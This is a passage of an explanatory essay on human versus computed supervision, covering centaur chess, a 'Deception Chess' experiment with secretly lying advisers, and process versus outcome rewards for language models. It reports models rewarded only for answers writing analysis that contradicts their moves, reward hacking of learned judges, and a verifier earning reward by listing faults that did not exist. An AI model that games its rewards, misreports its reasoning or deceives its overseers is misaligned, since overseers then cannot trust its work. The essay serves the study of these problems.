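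It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero, they may just have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers ran that comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero. Training on a concept's positions helped more than training on random ones, but it did so even on random test positions, so part of the benefit was general.

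The scores before studying don't show that a world champion would reject three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, because the researchers chose unusual positions and asked the grandmasters to find a move, which is harder than judging one that someone else proposes. Several of the grandmasters' comments were favourable after they saw AlphaZero's ideas. One grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural". The plan prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which breaks the usual rules about material and king safety.

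### When people stopped making engines stronger

Players who team up with an engine do something close to supervising its steps, since the engine proposes moves and they accept or overrule them. Kasparov introduced this kind of play as Advanced Chess. In June 1998, he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player used a computer running the engine Fritz 5 and had an hour per game. The match ended 3–3, but we can infer very little from that score about how much either man added to his engine.

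From 2005, online freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines, known as centaurs. In the best-known result, two amateurs from the United States, playing as ZackS, won the first tournament of the main series, PAL/CSS, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The team behind Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the second. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an International Master, won the sixth tournament, and that a 32-processor computer finished in sixth place.

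Individual tournament wins are weak evidence, because the teams also differed in hardware, software and preparation. Shoresh and Loewenstein look at the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 as a whole and describe human-computer teams as outperforming both the best humans and the best machines alone, so people probably did add strength in those years.

Measuring this also requires a judge. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of moves by freestyle teams and by engines alone. He first scored the moves with the engine Rybka 3, but in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he notes that many teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results. He therefore began repeating the study with Stockfish 4, which came from a different family of engines.

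*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) has the most detailed measurements. It follows 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017. In engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the engines but did not intervene during games. The players' ratings averaged about 1,800, and their engines' ratings about 3,155.

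| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher than their opponent was about 22 percentage points more likely to win, other things being equal. In centaur chess, this effect almost disappeared, and a player's ability to judge a position had little influence on the result.

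Some people were still consistently better than others at working with engines, which included choosing and tuning them, but this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to their chess strength. Krakowski and colleagues did not match centaurs against engines playing alone, so their figures can't show when centaurs stopped being stronger.

There is little later evidence on that question. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. Kasparov said the same year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the top machines. The human advantage probably disappeared sometime between 2008 and 2017, but a single tournament can't establish when.

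Having a person overrule a chess engine helps less as the engine improves. Suppose that overruling the engine gains 20 centipawns when the person is right and loses 60 when the person is wrong. The person has to be right three times out of four to break even. A stronger engine leaves fewer mistakes for the person to catch, so a disagreement is more often the person's error. People may also keep influencing the game in ways that don't help. *Human and computer preferences at chess* reports that people steer games towards positions with fewer reasonable options, even when they play together with a computer.

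### Advice from players who may be lying

An engine in a centaur team is at least designed to find the best move. In 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is a frequent topic, tested a harder case. A weak player played against a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. The aim was to see whether people could safely use advice from AI systems they couldn't trust.

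In *Deception Chess*, the organiser, Zane, describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated about 800 to 900, the advisers about 1500 to 1600, and the computer probably 1200 to 1300. Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70 percent chance that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser.

Move 21 shows how hard it was to judge the advice. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also thought it was best, so he made up a warning that the queen could be trapped. Alex chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

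On move 30, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to f7, a sacrifice he believed led to a winning endgame. Everyone else was suspicious of it, and Alex played something else. The position was good enough to win anyway. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting moves that look suspicious, even when they are right. An AI system trained on the approval of weaker judges would have a similar incentive to avoid such moves.

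Alex found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, and he could recognise good moves that he wouldn't have considered on his own. He doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill. The deceivers also made his task easier by giving mostly good advice early on to gain his trust. The computer then collapsed before Aphyer could do serious damage.

The skill gap was larger in the second game. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him and had to rely on general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. With time running out, Max followed a deceiver's advice to capture a rook with his knight, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. White then took Max's queen and eventually checkmated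 him.

Max was nevertheless better than Alex at spotting the liars. He was sure about one, and once he learned that there were two, he correctly named the other with 90 percent confidence. Knowing whom to distrust didn't prevent his loss, because he had to decide on each move before he had time to check it. He had also misunderstood the chess notation several times, so deception wasn't the only cause.

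Zane planned more games with longer time limits but held only these two. A simpler follow-up, *AI debate*, invited readers to judge two positions without an engine. For the first position, they read a prepared debate between two imaginary AI systems. Using separate positions like these would let researchers test many more judges and vary the gap in skill while keeping the moves the same.

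## What happens when language models learn chess from scored steps or from right answers alone?

A weak player struggles to judge a stronger player's moves, but Stockfish can judge a language model's moves because it plays far better than any language model. Unlike an engine, a language model also writes out its analysis before it moves, so researchers can reward it for the move alone or for both the move and the analysis, and compare the results.

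Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison most directly in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. When they rewarded only moves, their models chose much better moves but wrote worse analysis. When they also rewarded the analysis, the models wrote better analysis and played about as well.

### How Stockfish marks the analysis

A program can't easily check free-form text, so Kim and colleagues first taught their models a fixed format. They used a template to turn Stockfish's analysis of 10,000 positions into text. For each of the three best moves, the text includes a likely continuation, a score in pawns, a win rate, and whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate. It ends with the best move. After this training the models used the format reliably, but much of what they wrote about new positions was wrong.

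The models then practised on puzzles by reinforcement learning. A model wrote eight answers to each position, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. One version of each model earned its reward for the move, and another earned an additional reward for accurate claims. (Both also got a small reward for following the format.)

The program finds each claim by its fixed wording and checks it against Stockfish's analysis or the rules of chess. A win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, and the credit falls steadily to zero at 10 points. Suppose a model chooses a capture that Stockfish scores at +3.2 pawns, which converts to a win rate of 76.5 percent:

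| What the program checks | What the model wrote | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 72% | 0.56 |
| Score | +2.5 pawns | 0.79 |
| Continuation | First two of four moves correct | 0.70 |
| Capture | Correct piece and square | 1 |
| Check | Correctly states that there is none | 1 |
| Chosen move has the highest win rate in the text | Yes | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.84** |

If the move earns 0.75, this answer earns 1.59 in total, while the same move with every claim wrong earns 0.75. A model rewarded only for moves gets 0.75 for both answers, so its training doesn't favour the accurate text.

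In practice the claims don't count equally, because the training program shifts weight towards those a model gets wrong most often. The models soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight of claims about them fell from a seventh to a twentieth. The weight of claims about continuations, the hardest part, rose to almost a quarter.

### Better moves and worse analysis

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiment on two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. In this table, agreement is the share of positions in which the model played the move it had assigned the highest win rate.

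| Model | Training | Best move found | Estimated Elo | Agreement | Average win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 1160 | 96.1% | 31.0 points |
| | Format, then moves rewarded | 53.4% | 1670 | 72.1% | 45.2 points |
| | Format, then moves and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 1706 | 97.8% | 21.8 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 996 | 97.8% | 34.6 points |
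| | Format, then moves rewarded | 54.1% | 1670 | 31.2% | 73.2 points |
| | Format, then moves and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 1744 | 98.5% | 28.6 points |

Rewarding the claims did not measurably change how often the models found the best move. The test set had about 1,000 puzzles, so gaps of less than a percentage point could easily be due to chance. Two smaller Qwen3 models gave similar results, one slightly better with the extra reward and one slightly worse.

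Models rewarded only for their moves often wrote text with no real content. In one puzzle, such a model recommended a check and claimed a forced mate in 10 with a win rate above 99.99 percent. No such mate existed, and the model described its other candidate moves in almost the same words. Qwen3-8B described captures correctly 40 percent of the time after format training, 22 percent after training that rewarded only moves, and 62 percent after training that also rewarded its claims.

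The 31.2 percent agreement may partly reflect missing analysis, although Kim and colleagues read it as meaning that nearly 70 percent of the model's moves contradicted its own analysis. They count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. A model that wrote "50 percent" every time could never be more than 50 points off, so an average error of 73 points suggests that many win rates were missing. In the two smaller models, training on moves alone raised the average error to 100 points and cut agreement to zero, so those models had almost certainly stopped giving win rates in a form the program could read. Missing analysis is no more useful to a reader than false analysis, but it is less misleading.

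Three language models also graded explanations from models that found the best move equally often. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the Qwen3-8B version with rewarded claims 3.42 on average and the version without them 2.58. The format alone could account for much of this gap, because the lower-graded version had also skipped the format training, and the graders were instructed to favour specific details such as win rates but were not asked to check the numbers.

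### An engine as judge, and a move as the outcome

People decided which claims the models had to make, but they didn't judge whether the claims were true. They could hardly have done so, because each training run produced about 300,000 answers, most with several claims about two or three moves, which makes millions of claims. By comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* collected 800,000 human labels in all. The experiment is therefore evidence for scoring steps with a reliable automatic checker, but it doesn't show how well human markers would have done.

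The reward for moves came from the move-value network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. None of these models learned from winning or losing a game. In a chess game, a move's value is a score for a single step, and it counts as outcome supervision here only because the experiment treats the written analysis as the steps and the move as the final answer.

The training rewarded agreement between analysis and move, so the rise in agreement to 98 percent mostly shows that the training worked. The same is true of the win rates and captures. A better sign of general improvement is the share of Stockfish's top moves that the models considered, which none of the seven checks rewarded directly. Compared with training on moves alone, that share rose from 30 to 44 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 51 percent in the Llama model.

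Agreement also doesn't show that the analysis led to the move. Like QUEEN, these models could choose a move first and still earn full credit for agreement by writing the highest win rate beside it. The reward for accurate win rates only weakly discourages made-up numbers, since the average error was still more than twice the error at which that reward reaches zero. Kim and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as swapping two win rates before the model gives its move.

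In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested how much an explanation reveals about a move, using general language models with no special chess training. GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in endgame puzzles, and other models had to guess each move from the position and the explanation. Llama-3.3-70B guessed correctly 68 percent of the time. When Parfenova removed every mention of the move, its accuracy fell to 7 percent, barely above the 5 percent it reached from the position alone, so the explanations revealed almost nothing about the move beyond its name.

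Even so, text that comes before a model's answer can change that answer. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank the legal moves in 50 puzzles. The model put the correct move in its top three 42 percent of the time without an explanation, and 26 percent after reading a brief explanation from a different puzzle. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that the analysis influenced the moves of the models Kim and colleagues trained.

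### When right answers are too rare to learn from

Training on right answers works only if the model sometimes finds them. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on puzzle positions, using two kinds of reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the model's move, as estimated by the same move-value network.

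The dense reward generally worked better, and the sparse one failed completely for two of the three models, probably because the training compares eight answers to the same position. Under the sparse reward, if all eight are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. The dense reward still scores a decent second choice higher than a blunder. A model that finds the best move 2 percent of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 85 percent of positions, compared with 17 percent for a model that finds it 20 percent of the time.

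Both rewards in this experiment scored only the final move, although "dense" often refers to a reward for every step. The experiment therefore compared a graded score with a pass-or-fail one, and did not test scoring the reasoning.

Even with dense rewards, Hwang and colleagues' models stopped improving once they solved 25 to 30 percent of puzzles, while a chess network rated 1800 solves about 66 percent. Training them first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their analysis more thorough but didn't raise this limit, and one model got worse. Hwang and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of basic chess knowledge. Before the chess training, the models scored zero on a test of working out the position after one to five given moves. When they had to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

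Kim and colleagues report a much higher score, 53 to 55 percent, but the two sets of models may be about equally strong because the two teams counted differently. Hwang and colleagues gave credit for a puzzle only if every move was correct, whereas Kim and colleagues scored each position separately. A model that finds the right move 54 percent of the time would solve about 29 percent of two-move puzzles if its errors were independent.

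Later work supports the idea that missing knowledge was the problem. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved almost no puzzles. Stockfish supplied the solutions to about 39,000 puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash explained each one as if working it out for itself. After training on these explanations, the model found the right first move in 40.9 percent of test puzzles. Further training with a pass-or-fail reward for the move raised this to 48.1 percent.

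Tang and colleagues also tried giving half credit for a move that started or ended on the right square. The model then scored 39.3 percent, slightly worse than before the reinforcement learning. Partial credit had helped in Hwang and colleagues' work because it measured how good a move was. Credit for a matching square, like credit for captures, can favour bad moves, since a rook that lands on the right square may still be the wrong piece to move there.

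On the hardest puzzles, the model's score fell from 26 to 22 percent after training with the pass-or-fail reward. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's written reasoning didn't capture the logic of these puzzles, so the training had little to build on. That may be right, but there were only 100 such puzzles, so the drop could be chance.

### Does training on answers always spoil the reasoning?

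Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu found in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026, updated from a September 2025 preprint) that the effect of rewarding only right answers can depend on what the model learned beforehand. They first trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on single best moves, on best lines of four to six half-moves with the resulting change in score, or on one and then the other. Each version also trained on smaller amounts of other chess data. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to tasks such as choosing a move or listing a piece's legal moves.

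The table gives figures from before and after reinforcement learning. Move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the reasoning out of 10, partly on whether the answer followed from it.

| First trained mainly on | Move quality | Share of mentioned moves that were legal | Reasoning grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
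| Best lines | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The model trained on best moves often gave answers unrelated to its written reasoning. In one example, it discussed moving the king and activating the rooks, then pushed a pawn. It still became much better at choosing moves, and fewer of the moves it mentioned were illegal, although its training hadn't rewarded that. The version trained on both kinds of data chose the best moves and kept most of its reasoning grade.

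Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that a model trained on lines of moves learns how positions change and what they are worth, and can then put this into words. A model trained on best moves may learn to pick a move without being able to explain it, and then write a justification afterward.

The protection appeared only in their larger runs, though. In all nine smaller experiments the reasoning grade fell during reinforcement learning, including a drop from 4.2 to 2.4 after training on lines alone. The format Kim and colleagues taught also included continuations, and 10,000 examples of it didn't stop the analysis from deteriorating. A model may need a lot of such data before it helps, or the one good result with lines may be partly luck. The grades are also imperfect. Those for whether the answer followed from the reasoning had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with two authors' ratings.

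### Readable analysis and playing strength

Stockfish's readable handcrafted terms determined its score, whereas the language models in these experiments wrote readable analysis alongside their own internal calculations. Kim and colleagues could therefore reward accurate text without restricting how the model chose its move. The text improved and the model's play didn't get measurably weaker, but it didn't get clearly stronger either.

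Correcting the models' claims probably did little harm to their play partly because the checker, Stockfish, was so much stronger than the models, whose ratings were around 1700. Even large general models are far weaker than Stockfish. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model this weak disagrees with Stockfish about a position, the model is nearly always wrong, so correcting its claims rarely pushes it away from a good move.

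With a weaker checker, the reward for claims could conflict with the reward for moves. If Shannon's formula had supplied the win rates, a model that found a winning queen sacrifice would have had to describe it as losing to earn full credit for its claims, and then either play a worse move or contradict its own analysis. Researchers could measure how much the two rewards conflict by repeating the experiment with progressively weaker engines as the checker.

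## Has step supervision in mathematics followed the same course?

When researchers began scoring the steps in language models' mathematical solutions in 2022, they had no equivalent of Stockfish, so people scored them by hand. By the end of 2025, computed scores had replaced much of that work, and one leading laboratory had trained a model without scoring its steps at all.

### People mark the steps

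Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising steps with supervising final outcomes on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They reported how often the final answer was wrong and, separately, how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In an example of the second error, the problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

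For each problem a model wrote 96 solutions, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions written by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Whether its own answers were right | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Whether its own answers were right | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
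| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Solutions written by people, then scores from a reward model trained on human step labels | Reward model trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, rewarding correct final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitating people's written solutions, and it required only the numerical answer to each problem instead of a written solution. The reasoning seemed worse, but the markers often disagreed. The 19.8 percent reasoning error rate would be 7.9 percent if both markers had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

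The reward model trained on final answers did surprisingly well. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains that such a model estimates the chance of a right answer at every point in a solution, even though its training labels record only the outcome. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77 percent. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this reward model instead of the human-labelled one in the last row, the error rates were 12.7 and 3.4 percent, so the human step labels brought no measurable benefit there.

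They had fewer than 10,000 human step labels, though. OpenAI collected 800,000 for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used harder, competition-style problems from the MATH collection. Lightman and colleagues' reward model chose among many solutions to each problem and picked one with the right answer 78 percent of the time. It did better than a model trained on final answers, and OpenAI reports that its lead grew as the number of solutions rose. A larger set of solutions probably contains more wrong ones that look convincing, so the reward model has to be better at rejecting them.

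OpenAI described this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method it considered safer also performed better. It limited the claim to mathematics and said nobody knew how far the result would generalise. The test used the step scores only to choose among solutions, so it doesn't show that the scores stay reliable when a model is trained to maximise them.

### Scores from continuations

Human labels were expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with labels based on final answers. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. A second language model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the step's label depends on whether those attempts reach the correct answer.

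In one of their test problems, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term must therefore be 0, so the sequence falls by 3 each time and the 13th term is −18. The table follows a solution with two mistakes that a model actually made, but the counts in the table are invented.

| Line of the solution | Completions that reach −18 | Share that succeed | Label if one success is enough |
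|---|---|---|---|
| Call the difference between neighbouring terms d | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| The first six terms add up to 90 + 15d (the correct sum is 108 + 15d) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Therefore d = −2 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a weakness of the cruder label, which counts the line with the wrong sum as good because one completion happened to recover from it. If each completion has a 10 percent chance of recovering, the chance that at least one recovers is 34 percent with four completions and 57 percent with eight. Shao and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. The crude labels were right 86 percent of the time with four completions and became less accurate with more, while the share of completions that succeeded came closer to human judgement.

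A chess value network, trained on the results of games, estimates the chance of success from a position, much as Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from a step. The network usually sees only one result for a given position and has to learn from similar positions, whereas Math-Shepherd completes the solution eight times from each step before training a reward model on the labels. Both scores also depend on the player or model that continues, since a weak model can fail to reach the answer even when the algebra so far is correct. Math-Shepherd reports that using larger models to complete the solutions produced better labels.

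A reward model trained on the computed labels chose among 256 solutions to each of a set of MATH problems, all generated by the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. It picked the right answer to 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 40.4 percent for a model trained on final answers and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. The computed labels also beat OpenAI's human labels on MATH, but the comparison was uneven because there were four times as many computed labels, and the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differed from those in the test.

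The reward model could also become weaker than the model it was judging. Before reinforcement learning, using it to choose among the language model Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3 percent accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1 percent for a majority vote. Afterwards, it gave 41.1 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the vote. The later gap is about six problems in 500 and could be chance, but small reward models also did worse than a majority vote when they judged a much larger model's solutions. Shao and colleagues concluded that the reward model should be stronger than the model it judges.

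### Promise and validity

A high share of successful completions shows that a step is promising, but the step may still be invalid. If a solution correctly states x = 1003 without deriving it (a "miracle step"), a completer that continues from there will probably get the right answer eight times out of eight, which gives the step a score of 1.0.

*R-PRM* (2025) notes that labels from completions inevitably contain bias and noise, and take a lot of computing to produce. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, tried to improve these labels by combining completions with a language model that judges each step directly. Such a judge could catch the miracle step, since it can check whether the line follows from those above. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes a judge that writes out its checks before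 it scores a step. This judge beat earlier ones with only 1 percent of the labels in OpenAI's collection, or roughly 8,000, so people still supplied labels, but far fewer.

Another proposal, made in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.50 at the start, rises to 0.75 after a useful step, stays there while the model restates the question, and drops to 0.25 after a mistake. The final answer is wrong, so the chance ends at 0. The rewards are +0.25, 0, −0.50 and −0.25. If the reward were instead the chance of success after each step, restating the question would get the same reward as the useful step.

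The rewards add up to −0.50, which is the final result minus the chance of success at the start. They work like the changes in potential that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended. *Rewarding Progress* also recommends measuring the change with a different model from the one in training. A model that fails from nearly any point in a solution would show no progress after a good step, and one that recovers from any mistake would show no loss after a bad step. Searches guided by these scores were over 8 percent more accurate than searches guided by outcome reward models, and needed between a fifth and two thirds as much computing.

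### DeepSeek returns to final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model that learned to reason without any scores for its reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

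*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek dropped process reward models after trying them early in the project. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether it is correct. A learned judge also leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being good. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more computing and complicates the work.

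The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward as a sum over steps and warns that such rewards are easier to hack if they are badly specified. For example, a model that earns a point for every valid step can score more by adding trivial steps. Minimax search has a similar problem with errors in an evaluation function.

But reward hacking is a problem with learned judges in general, not just those that score steps. DeepSeek cited it as a reason to avoid learned reward models for reasoning, "whether outcome-based or process-based", and kept that explanation in the January 2026 version of its paper. When it later trained R1 on general requests, it needed a learned judge of whole answers, but used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

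AlphaZero's developers could have made DeepSeek's other argument. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and that a model trained to copy human examples could do no better than those examples. R1-Zero is weaker evidence for this than AlphaZero was, because it started as a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek kept the language reward even though it made the model slightly less accurate.

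### Is it harder to learn from outcomes?

Outcome supervision provides only one label for all the steps in a solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* nonetheless proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, it is no harder statistically than step supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The extra data needed may therefore grow with the number of steps, its square or some other fixed power, but not exponentially. For a solution of 50 steps, 50 squared is 2,500, while 2 to the power of 50 is about a thousand trillion.

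A factor of 2,500 would still matter to anyone paying for the data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that existing training methods reach the limit. Its authors suggest that any advantage of step supervision in experiments probably comes from flaws in the algorithms. The theorem also assumes good coverage, which roughly means that the training data include enough of the situations a good solver would meet. The chess models that almost never found the best move had no such data, and they learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward.

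The paper also connects the two kinds of supervision by showing that any policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal step reward if a program can check answers or can complete solutions from any step. The advantage of a step is how much better the expected result is after that step than after the policy's usual next step. This is close to the measure of progress in *Rewarding Progress*, and it is calculated from results without human labels.

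An answer check still does not detect bad reasoning. If a sound solution and an unsound one both get full marks for answering 12, more data of the same kind will not teach the model to prefer the sound one.

### Checking proofs

Final-answer rewards are no use when the task is to prove a theorem, because the problem already states the conclusion. By late 2025, DeepSeek was scoring reasoning again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score whole proofs: 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal flaws. The team then trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

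The verifier could receive full reward by predicting the right score while listing faults that did not exist. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. After the team added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores were as accurate as before.

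The model that wrote proofs also had to assess them. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore earned 0.24 if the model rated it worthless and nothing if the model rated it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the human markers with many independent runs of the verifier and the checking model. DeepSeekMath-V2 then solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. Mathematicians marked these final proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's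 own verifier.

*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, using step labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. To stop the verifier from giving every step the same label, the step reward for a flawed proof multiplies the share of correct steps the verifier accepts by the share of wrong steps it catches, so accepting every step earns 0. Accepting six of eight correct steps and catching one of two wrong ones earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

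### Do step checks add anything to answer checks?

In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) tested step rewards outside mathematics, on a task with unusually clear steps. A model reads a medical trial, answers a fixed series of questions about how the trial was run, and rates its risk of bias. Published guidelines specify which rating follows from which answers, so a simple program can compare every step with an answer key. Pronesti and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards.

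| Reward | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| Final rating only | 81.5% |
| Final rating, plus steps scored by a general language model | 78.2% |
| Final rating, plus steps scored by a medical reward model | 76.8% |
| Final rating, plus steps checked by rule | 87.9% |
| Steps checked by rule, without the final rating | 40.2% |

Pronesti and colleagues write that training with learned judges worked better than training with the final rating alone, but their own figures show that it worked worse. Those figures support DeepSeek's distrust of learned judges. The gain from rule-based checks shows that step rewards can help when the checking is reliable. However, these checks still relied on machine judgement, because another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written the answer key for the steps. The last row also shows that the result still had to be checked even when the steps were.

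A learned judge has done better in mathematics. *PRIME* (2026) added a language model's check of the derivation to the usual check of the answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Learned step judges don't always make training worse, even if they carry the risk that DeepSeek described.

Researchers have found ways to reduce that risk. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method for training models to write code. The method rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so a model gains nothing by fooling the judge if its program is wrong. Another method derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model during training, which avoids a separate round of labelling.

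### Where the parallel with chess holds

Mathematics followed chess in replacing human scores with computed ones, for similar reasons. People couldn't mark enough steps, and marking them became harder as the systems improved. The change was much faster in mathematics. It took about three years to get from DeepMind's hand-marked word problems to DeepSeek's automated marking of proofs, while Stockfish dropped its last handcrafted terms more than seventy years after Shannon's formula.

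Step scores played a different role in mathematics. Chess engines never stopped scoring individual positions, and Stockfish's documented training recipes give those scores more weight than game results, whereas R1-Zero was trained without step scores. Steps are easier to define and score in chess. A small network can score the position after a move in a fraction of a millisecond, while a step of reasoning has no agreed length, and scoring one may take eight more attempts at the whole problem.

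The parallel with chess fails because the two fields define success differently. A chess engine doesn't need a sound explanation to win, so Stockfish could discard its readable evaluation terms and still win. A mathematical proof fails if any step is invalid, even if its conclusion is true. Problems with a numerical answer lie in between, because the answer can be right when the working is wrong. In one example, a model correctly answers that a reader with 120 pages left needs four hours, but its calculation treats 60 − 90 as a number of pages, and a student who copied it would learn that mistake.

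Human knowledge also plays a different part in mathematics than in chess. "A queen is worth nine pawns" is an estimate, and results can show that it is wrong in a given position, as they did with the supposed draw of a knight against two bishops. The rule that each line must follow from earlier ones is part of what a proof means, so computation can't show that good proofs do without it. A person can misapply the rule and pass a faulty step, which is a reason to replace the person with a better checker that applies the same rule.

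Human judgement about which approach looks promising is more like chess evaluation. A mathematician might reject an odd substitution that leads to a short proof, just as a grandmaster might reject AlphaZero's bishop move. Scores based on completions will probably become the better guide for choosing an approach, provided something else checks that the finished proof is valid.

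## Does the chess record weaken the safety case for supervising steps?

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, made the safety case for supervising steps in 2022. By then the strongest chess engines had largely stopped relying on human judgement of positions. But the safety case starts from tasks where nobody can soon tell whether a model has succeeded, whereas chess engines and models that write proofs learn from tasks where a person or a program can.

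### Ought's case

Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust a plan they can't test first. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had launched others like it. People could come to trust an AI system in the same way if developers divided its work into understandable steps and supervised each one.

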